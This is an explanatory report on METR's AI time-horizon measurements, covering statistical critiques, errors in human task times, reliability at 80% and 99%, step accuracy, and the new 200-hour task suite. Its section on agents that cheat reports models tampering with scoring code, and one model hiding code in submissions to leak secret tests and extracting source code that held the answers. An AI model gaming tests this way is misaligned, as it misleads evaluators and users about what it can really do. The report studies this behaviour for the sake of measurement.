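$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta_i$ replaces $f(\log_2 t)$ in the first formula. The term $\xi_{F(i)}$ shifts the difficulty of all the tasks in a family together, and $\varepsilon_i$ shifts the difficulty of a single task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The model gets the success curve for one-hour tasks by averaging over the range of difficulties that tasks of that length tend to have.

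The second statistical model also accounts for similarity between an AI model's repeated runs on the same task. If these runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks, and the statistical model gives them less weight.

Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 accuracy measures they report. Much of the gain came from six AI models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new estimates put some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the new curves nearly match the shared-slope curve, so this work doesn't settle whether Opus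 4.6's horizon is 12 hours or 7.

The conversion from time to difficulty is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI model on average. METR's chart shows every tenfold rise in the horizon as an equal step, but the extra ability a model needs for each rise depends on where it starts. For example, if difficulty increases by half a unit between 3 and 30 minutes and by two units between 30 minutes and 5 hours, the second tenfold rise requires four times as much extra ability as the first.

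The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, a 17-fold increase that spans the whole flat stretch. Some of that increase probably took less improvement than the same multiple would elsewhere. One possible cause of the flat stretch is the time METR's baseliners spent reading instructions and submitting their work, which takes up much of a short task but does little to make it harder for an AI model.

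The flat stretch affects the overall trend less. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability, $\alpha_j$, on a suitably stretched scale and found them almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). They were a closer match than the horizons from their own model. METR's chart may therefore show ability well, with labels in minutes and hours that are only roughly right. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the chart's exponential growth, which comes from the data, since none of the fits uses release dates.

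The labels could become less accurate as tasks get longer. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. If it flattened out again, a modest improvement in ability could raise horizons from days to weeks, and METR's current method would not show how small the improvement was.

### How much a handful of tasks can matter

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, points out that the leading models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public. The post argues that a company training its model heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning could pass one or two more of them and gain a noticeably longer horizon, even without METR in mind. OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at such skills.

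In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin raises a related worry, that models may have already seen some of the tasks. He matched 35 of the HCAST task families in METR's original suite to published information about them. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. He concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk that models succeed from memory.

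Barry's comparison of public and private tasks is the best available check. By his count, the instructions and solutions are public for only 34 of the 228 tasks in the current suite: 28 from HCAST, all five from RE-Bench and one of the one-step questions. Removing them changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. Memorised answers to the public tasks therefore can't explain much of the trend. His comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from practising similar tasks, which is the main concern in the gaming post.

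Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench:

| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Write code in Rust for programming-contest problems | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's scrambled table of words | 50% | 100% |

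Opus 4.6's success on RE-Bench looks legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The model is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, which are what RE-Bench consists of. But a few problems of one type account for most of a gap of almost five hours, so the gaming post is right about how fragile a single horizon is.

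A commenter on that post replied that the evidence for the exponential trend includes six years of models and similar trends in other datasets, as well as those few tasks. This is a good defence of the trend, but not of the horizon estimate for the newest model. Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's confidence intervals include this uncertainty.

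Those intervals can make models look harder to tell apart than they are. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. METR calculates each model's interval separately, which ignores that both models took the same tasks. To test whether one model is better, METR would need to use the same resampled tasks for both models and look at the ratio of their horizons.

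### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times. Witkin thinks these errors are serious enough to make the whole chart meaningless. The original suite had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, by people METR found mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower people earned more.

The pay scheme also rewarded speed. HCAST baseliners received $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded also got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task averaging four hours, someone paid $100 an hour would earn $100 by taking an hour longer but would risk losing a $400 speed bonus. The extra hour would raise their expected pay only if it reduced their chance of being fastest by less than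 25 percentage points. People with no chance of the speed bonus had a reason to take their time, so some inflation of the recorded times is likely.

Random errors in task times also matter, even if they are as often too high as too low. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, just as top exam scorers are disproportionately people who had a lucky day. This makes the strongest models' horizons too long. Barry first tested the effect by treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

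He then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added more random error to the human times, created 200 altered datasets at each level of error, and measured how the horizons changed as the error grew. Extending that pattern back to zero error gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. The extrapolation is uncertain, because doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Estimates for models before Opus 4.5 barely changed, so noise may have made the most recent growth look somewhat faster than it was.

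*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) suggests that another error has the opposite effect. Accounting for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's calculations didn't include failed attempts. The two corrections might roughly cancel for the newest models, but nobody has combined them in one analysis.

When ErnestScribbler also accounted for the uncertainty in each task's human time, the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider, a modest change for intervals that often span a factor of four or more. But if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

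The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between horizons. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it shifts the date when models reach any given horizon by about five months.

Witkin's reply is that the errors are not the same for every task. METR's baseliners were often working outside their speciality, and he expects that specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the real growth in horizons was slower than METR's chart shows. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Going from 4 minutes, roughly GPT-4's horizon, to 16 hours takes 7.9 doublings. Suppose that the human times are right at 4 minutes and increasingly exaggerated for longer tasks:

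| Exaggeration at 16 hours | Real doublings | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 129 days | 7.1× |
| 2 times | 6.9 | 148 days | 5.5× |
| 5 times | 5.6 | 183 days | 4.0× |
| 18 times | 3.7 | 273 days | 2.5× |

The last two rows use the smallest and largest advantages that METR's own maintainers had over outside contractors. These are extreme cases because the maintainers already knew the code, which even a specialist new to a project wouldn't. Accounting for Witkin's objection could make the estimated growth much slower, but it can't eliminate it.

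ErnestScribbler identifies a bias that could have the opposite effect. If stronger baseliners tended to take on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the time horizon would be growing faster than it appears to be. METR hasn't released the data needed to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

METR acknowledges on its estimates page that its human times are probably too long for experienced professionals and better fit a new hire or a freelancer. But three people from METR's network may not represent freelancers either.

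### Which growth path the data support

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that several growth paths fit the horizons about equally well. METR's replies address only some of these paths. Its comparison of growth curves, which favoured the exponential, covers only models up to March 2025. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Moss's argument is strong on this point, because a slowdown that hasn't started would not show up in the data.

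Different exponential growth rates are hard to tell apart over a few months. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Four months later, a doubling time of 196 days would give 7.5 hours, 129 days would give 9.4 hours and 89 days would give 12.7 hours. Mythos Preview, which METR tested at about that point, has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. All three rates are compatible with these two results.

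Moss also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing a one-hour task of typical difficulty. If half of all one-hour tasks are two units easier than that on the Rasch scale and half are two units harder, the agent passes 97% of the easier ones and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall.

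The effect is real, but METR's method should already capture much of it. METR fits its curve to results on all tasks, hard and easy, so a wide spread of difficulty produces a shallower curve and a shorter 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's second model averages over the spread explicitly, and for the strongest models its curve nearly matches the simpler model's. Barry found that most alternative methods make recent 80% horizons longer. A tenfold overstatement is hard to reconcile with these results. Moss himself estimates that it would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

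A different definition of the horizon can change the growth rate far more than any correction to METR's data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human results to estimate how people's success rate changes with task length, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate drops below people's. The horizon defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

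Much of the difference arises because the human and agent curves have similar slopes, so a small shift in either one moves their crossing point a long way. For example, if the human curve has a slope of 0.4 and a 50% point at 90 minutes, and an agent's curve has a slope of 0.6, doubling the agent's 50% horizon from one hour to two moves the crossing point from 27 minutes to 213 minutes, an eightfold rise. The human curve is also the weakest part of METR's data, because Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made people's success rates artificially low. The 1.9-month figure is therefore poor evidence that progress is three times faster than METR estimates.

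### Runs in which the agent cheats

All these analyses assume that the recorded passes and failures are correct, though METR's reviewers may have missed some passes achieved by cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that got impossibly high scores by tampering with the scoring code or the task's set-up. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they apparently understood that users wouldn't want them to cheat.

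Cheating matters most on long tasks because there are few of them. Metavert, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, says reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. If an agent seemed to pass half of its eight-hour tasks and 16% of those passes were cheating, its real success rate would be 42%. With a slope of 0.6, a curve through that point would give a horizon of 4.7 hours instead of 8. METR normally changes the cheating runs it detects to failures, so Metavert's conclusion that cheating inflates the long end of METR's curves applies to the published horizons only where reviewers missed the cheating.

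With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this correction came to dominate the result. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

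| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and almost nothing was left to constrain how far the curve extended. Counting those runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could, but nobody knows how often either assumption is true.

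METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as a new data point for the trend.

According to METR, the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats. Under METR's standard method, two equally capable models can get different horizons because one cheats less often. A company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training the model to cheat less, without making it any better at long tasks.

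## Time horizons at the reliability that costly errors demand

An agent that fails half the time is worth using only if its failures are cheap. Suppose a success gains $G$, a failure loses $L$, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. Delegating the task pays on average if $pG - (1-p)L$ is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the agent breaks even at a 50% success rate. It needs 80% if a failure loses four times as much, and 99% if a failure loses 99 times as much. The relevant time horizon therefore depends on how much a failure loses relative to what a success gains.

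If the two-day software job from the start of the report is worth €1,000 and a bad attempt costs €100 to spot and throw away, delegation pays at any success rate above 9%, so the 50% horizon is too strict. If the bank transfer described there saves €1 of a clerk's time and a misdirected payment loses €20,000, the agent needs to succeed 99.995% of the time, or about 19,999 times in 20,000.

This formula compares delegating a task with not doing it at all. If a person would otherwise do it, with success rate $q$ and at an extra cost of $c$, the agent only needs $p > q - c/(G+L)$. When $G+L$ is €10,000 and the agent saves €500, it can be five percentage points less reliable than the person and still break even. People fail at long tasks too, which is one argument for the human-based horizon in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*

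### The half-life model

The 80% and 99% horizons depend on the shape of the success curve well away from its 50% point. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed the simplest shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

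$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, which is now also the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

Setting $S(t) = p$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

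The 80% horizon is $0.32h$ and the 99% horizon is $0.0145h$, or about $h/69$. Beyond that, each extra nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so reaching the same horizon with an extra nine takes about two more years at the seven-month doubling time, or about 14 months at METR's more recent estimate of 129 days.

One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task consisted of many small subtasks, the agent had to pass all of them, and it never recovered from a mistake. The chance of success doesn't depend on how finely the task is divided, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

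Ord drew half-life curves over METR's published results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter fewer. He didn't run a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, not far from the predicted third. The human baseliners fitted much worse. They had a 50% success rate at an hour and a half and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's own figure for 12 hours is 6.25%, but he halved the success rate at each doubling instead of squaring it.)

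### Curves that agree at 50% and differ at 99%

METR's logistic curve has a different formula for the horizon at success rate $p$, which METR gives as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope. A third option is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ to the half-life model:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}, \qquad t_p = h\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/\kappa}.$$

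With $\kappa = 1$, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out.

The table below describes a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a logistic slope of 0.6. These numbers are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The last column shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 12 hours if every horizon kept doubling every 129 days.

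| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for 12 hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 2.2 years |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 3.6 years |
| Logistic, $\beta = 0.6$ | 71 minutes | 20 seconds | 3.9 years |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.43$ | 52 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 5.0 years |

The half-life and logistic curves give the same time horizon at 50% reliability, but their horizons differ about threefold at 80% and thirtyfold at 99%. The last Weibull curve is as steep as the logistic curve at 12 hours, so it would be hard to distinguish the two using results on tasks of roughly that length, but its 99% horizon is one-eighth as long.

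Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026. His paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes Weibull fits to METR's data in which $\kappa$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord found the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, so he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's own comparison doesn't settle which curve is right either, because both predicted results on held-out task families about equally well.

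For the logistic curve, the break-even formula and the horizon formula combine neatly. At break-even, $1/p - 1$ equals $G/L$, so the longest task worth delegating is

$$t^* = h\left(\frac{G}{L}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the success curve has a slope of 0.6, making failures ten times as costly relative to the gain from success shortens the longest task worth giving the model by a factor of 46. Doubling the 50% horizon only doubles that length. A company for which failures are very costly would therefore gain far more from a steeper curve than from the next few months of progress along the usual trend.

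The logistic curve can't describe a chain of equal, independent steps. A 12-hour task contains about 2,100 pieces of 20 seconds. If the agent passed each piece independently 99% of the time and had to pass them all, it would complete the task about once in two billion attempts, rather than half the time. So either agents recover from many of their mistakes, or their failures on short tasks come mostly from a few unusually hard or faulty tasks.

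### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. If one task in 50 is impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores only 98% and so has no 99% horizon. An agent that randomly fails one task in 200, however short the tasks are, has a 99% horizon but no 99.9% horizon.

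The number of tasks needed follows from the rule of three. If an agent's true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$, or about $e^{-fn}$, which drops to 5% when $fn$ is about 3. So if an agent completes $n$ tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tasks with no failures, about 470 with one failure, and about 630 with two.

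An agent that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

An agent that passed all 66 of METR's one-step questions could still have a failure rate of 4.5% on questions of that kind. Nguyen and Fithian found that runs on the same task tend to have the same result, so running each question five times wouldn't rule this out. Measuring a 99% horizon requires hundreds of different tasks at each of several lengths.

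METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the original data. According to Ord, the shape parameter also changed little as models improved, which supports the same expectation. But if the slope $\beta$ rose only from 0.6 to 0.7, the 99% horizon would triple with no change in the 50% horizon. Such a change would be hard to notice in the 80% horizon of a single new model, because reasonable methods already disagree by a factor of two about the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6.

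### Step accuracy and the length of a task

Another way to estimate reliability is to measure single steps, which are quick to test in large numbers, and calculate what happens over long sequences. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same idea as the half-life model but count steps instead of minutes. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate $s$ is

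$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step benchmark, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially at a steady rate even as gains in step accuracy shrink.

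Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by giving models a long task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

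In a test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a constant accuracy per step explained these results, it would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would then account for a fivefold difference in length. Under the same assumption, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be only about 98 additions.

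Step accuracy fell as the number of turns grew, and Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the models' past answers. When the history contained only correct answers, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, although the largest models had almost no drop. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, in larger models too, presumably because models have learned to continue text in the style of what came before.

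Letting Qwen3 models reason before each answer removed this second effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Nearly all current agents reason this way, so earlier errors leading to later ones may be less of a problem for them than the 2025 results suggest. An adding task can't show how agents behave when they have many possible actions and can make mistakes that are hard to see.

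Self-correction breaks the constant-rate assumption in the other direction. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has a tenth of the effective error rate, so it can complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues' measure of task accuracy doesn't credit such repairs. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. These runs show how repairs go wrong but not how often, because most runs with successful repairs didn't fail and so weren't in the sample.

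### Whether agents fail faster as a task goes on

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a Weibull shape below 1 even if an agent's hazard rate is constant on every task. In his second article, Ord interprets such a shape to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. If an agent with constant hazard rates has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, 27% of its runs fail in the first hour. Of the runs that survive four hours, only 7% fail in the fifth, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed by then.

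Ord acknowledged this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Agents' failure rates differ between kinds of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks of under five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of over two hours, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

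Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazard rates, or from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. The curve shows only that the shape $\kappa$ within a task is at least the slope $\beta$. Better measurements of the curve couldn't distinguish these possibilities, so the Weibull fits are not evidence that agents become more dependable as a task goes on.

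Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises during a task, the two shorter runs are more likely to both succeed than the longer run is to succeed. When Zhao applied this test to METR's current data, the results pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models. But when the data included only tasks that METR had timed people on, the results were inconclusive for all ten.

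The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step used the previous result. The 24-step chain was the first half of the 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three more experiments found lower accuracy on the shared steps, one of them with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. At least half of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). These models reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length.

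The hazard rate rose within these chains. If it had been steady or falling, the share of 48-step runs still correct at the end would have been at least the square of the share still correct at step 24, for each chain. In the first experiment, the share at the end was below that minimum by an average of 50 percentage points. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a similar pattern in nine mostly small or older models. A constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, yet in the long runs average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A constant-rate curve can therefore fit the final results well even when the rate changes during a run.

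*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a possible explanation for a rising failure rate. It proposes that small errors in a model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the text, build up until they cross a threshold and the model gives a wrong answer. Such failures should be rare at first and become common later. The paper's formula agreed well with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many repetitive tasks, with some exceptions.

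All of these experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't establish how the hazard rate changes while an agent spends six hours debugging a program. For METR's whole mixture of tasks, only the overall curve matters. How the hazard rate changes within a task matters most to a company that repeatedly delegates one kind of task. If the company's tasks had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a rising hazard rate with $\kappa = 2$, its 99% horizon would be 87 minutes instead of 20 seconds. The company could learn whether its hazard rate rises only by testing the agent on those tasks.

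### Checks between steps

A company can also delegate longer tasks by checking the work along the way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how many steps an agent may take between checks. They assume only that each step is right with probability at least $p$ if all the earlier ones were, so errors need not be independent. The chance that $L$ steps in a row are right is then at least $p^L$. With 95% step accuracy, an agent can take 13 steps before this lower bound falls below 50%, 4 before it falls below 80%, and none if it must stay at 99% or above. With 99.9% step accuracy, the agent can take ten steps and still meet the 99% requirement.

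Restarting from an intermediate result may also lower the failure rate, but only if someone has verified that result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about its level on a short task.

Reviewing an agent's work also lowers the success rate it needs. Suppose a failure loses 99 times what a success gains, but a reviewer catches nine failures in ten before they do harm. The average loss per failure is then a tenth as large, so the agent breaks even at a success rate of about 91% instead of 99%. On the logistic curve from the example, the longest task worth delegating rises from 20 seconds to 16 minutes, not counting the cost of the review.

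Checking more often can raise the chance that an error goes uncorrected, because each check can fail. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent with 95% step accuracy works through 100 steps, and each check corrects an error 99% of the time. With a check every 13 steps, the chance that at least one check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, it is at most 1%. The single check may be enough if every mistake can be undone, but if the agent sends a bank transfer at step 40 that can't be undone, a check has to come before that step.

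## Whether the time horizon carries over to longer and less tidy work

By May 2026 the best models' time horizons had exceeded the roughly 16 hours that METR's task suite could measure. In November METR published results on a new suite with tasks of up to 200 hours. The horizon was still doubling every three to four months, and the best models could finish tasks that take a person a full working week. Yet OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. Part of this gap comes from weaker performance on messier work, and part depends on who judges the result, which tasks people choose to hand over, and whose working time counts as the length of a task.

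### Tasks of up to 200 hours

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update covers abilities that matter for automating AI research and development (R&D) and includes a new task suite, TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two kinds of added tasks, those that should take people far longer than the old ones and those that are more open-ended.

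METR still measures difficulty by human working time, but the times for the longest tasks are estimates. Timing people on them would be expensive. Three successful attempts at a 200-hour task would take 600 hours. At $100 an hour, the top rate METR paid for its earlier timings, that comes to $60,000, not counting bonuses or failed attempts.

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The interval allows very different futures. The last column below shows how long a model with a 40-hour horizon would take to reach 200 hours, the length of the longest tasks in TH2:

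| Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52× | 5 months |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 8 months |
| 4.9 months | 5.5× | 11 months |

All three rates are faster than the long-run trend since 2019, in which the horizon doubled every six to seven months. But the interval includes the 129 days, or about 4.2 months, that METR's previous suite gave for models released since 2023. The new tasks therefore support the faster recent trend but don't show that growth has sped up again. They also may not stay useful for long. If a model has a 40-hour horizon in late 2026, then at the central estimate a later model would reach the top of the suite by the summer of 2027, and horizon estimates would become unreliable before then.

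The 40-hour figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information for the claim that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. That is a looser claim than a 50% horizon of exactly 40 hours, so the figure is only a rough guide, but we can still use it to check two forecasts by Ajeya Cotra of METR. In January, she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on the kind of software task in METR's old suite. If a working week is about right, the January forecast was too low and the March forecast was probably too high.

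Errors in the estimated task times could again distort the newest part of the trend. An increase from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in the spring to 40 hours is 1.3 doublings. If researchers had overestimated the week-long tasks by a factor of two and got the 16-hour tasks right, the increase would be only 0.3 doublings.

Kinniment and colleagues also found somewhat weaker results on costlier tasks of the same length, which suggests that length alone doesn't capture difficulty. In METR's related work on AI research, the cost of a task is the money spent on labour, the text a model processes, and computing time for experiments. By that definition, a weekend of training runs on rented chips is costly even if every mistake in it can be undone. The two-minute bank transfer from the start of the report is very cheap, although one error in it loses €20,000. The weaker results on costly tasks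 therefore don't show whether agents become less dependable when their errors do more damage.

### Judgment when feedback is slow or unclear

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can run tests or check a proof in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was worth choosing may take months, and the answer may still be disputed. METR therefore included tasks in which success depends on judgment.

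In one of the two tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Evaluation design is hard to learn from feedback because a design's faults appear late. A design that looks sensible on paper can turn out to have a scoring rule that models can exploit, or to be about equally hard for every model. In the philosophical task, no test can check an argument about decision theory, so the standard has to be the judgment of people who are good at such arguments, and those people disagree. A model's measured shortfall therefore depends partly on who sets the standard.

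Models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated the designs from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". This seems inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would put to use. The ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because they show that the newer designs are better but not by how much. A small improvement can move a model from just below a threshold to just above it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain hard to establish.

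Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He points to LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, as a way to measure even philosophical reasoning. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

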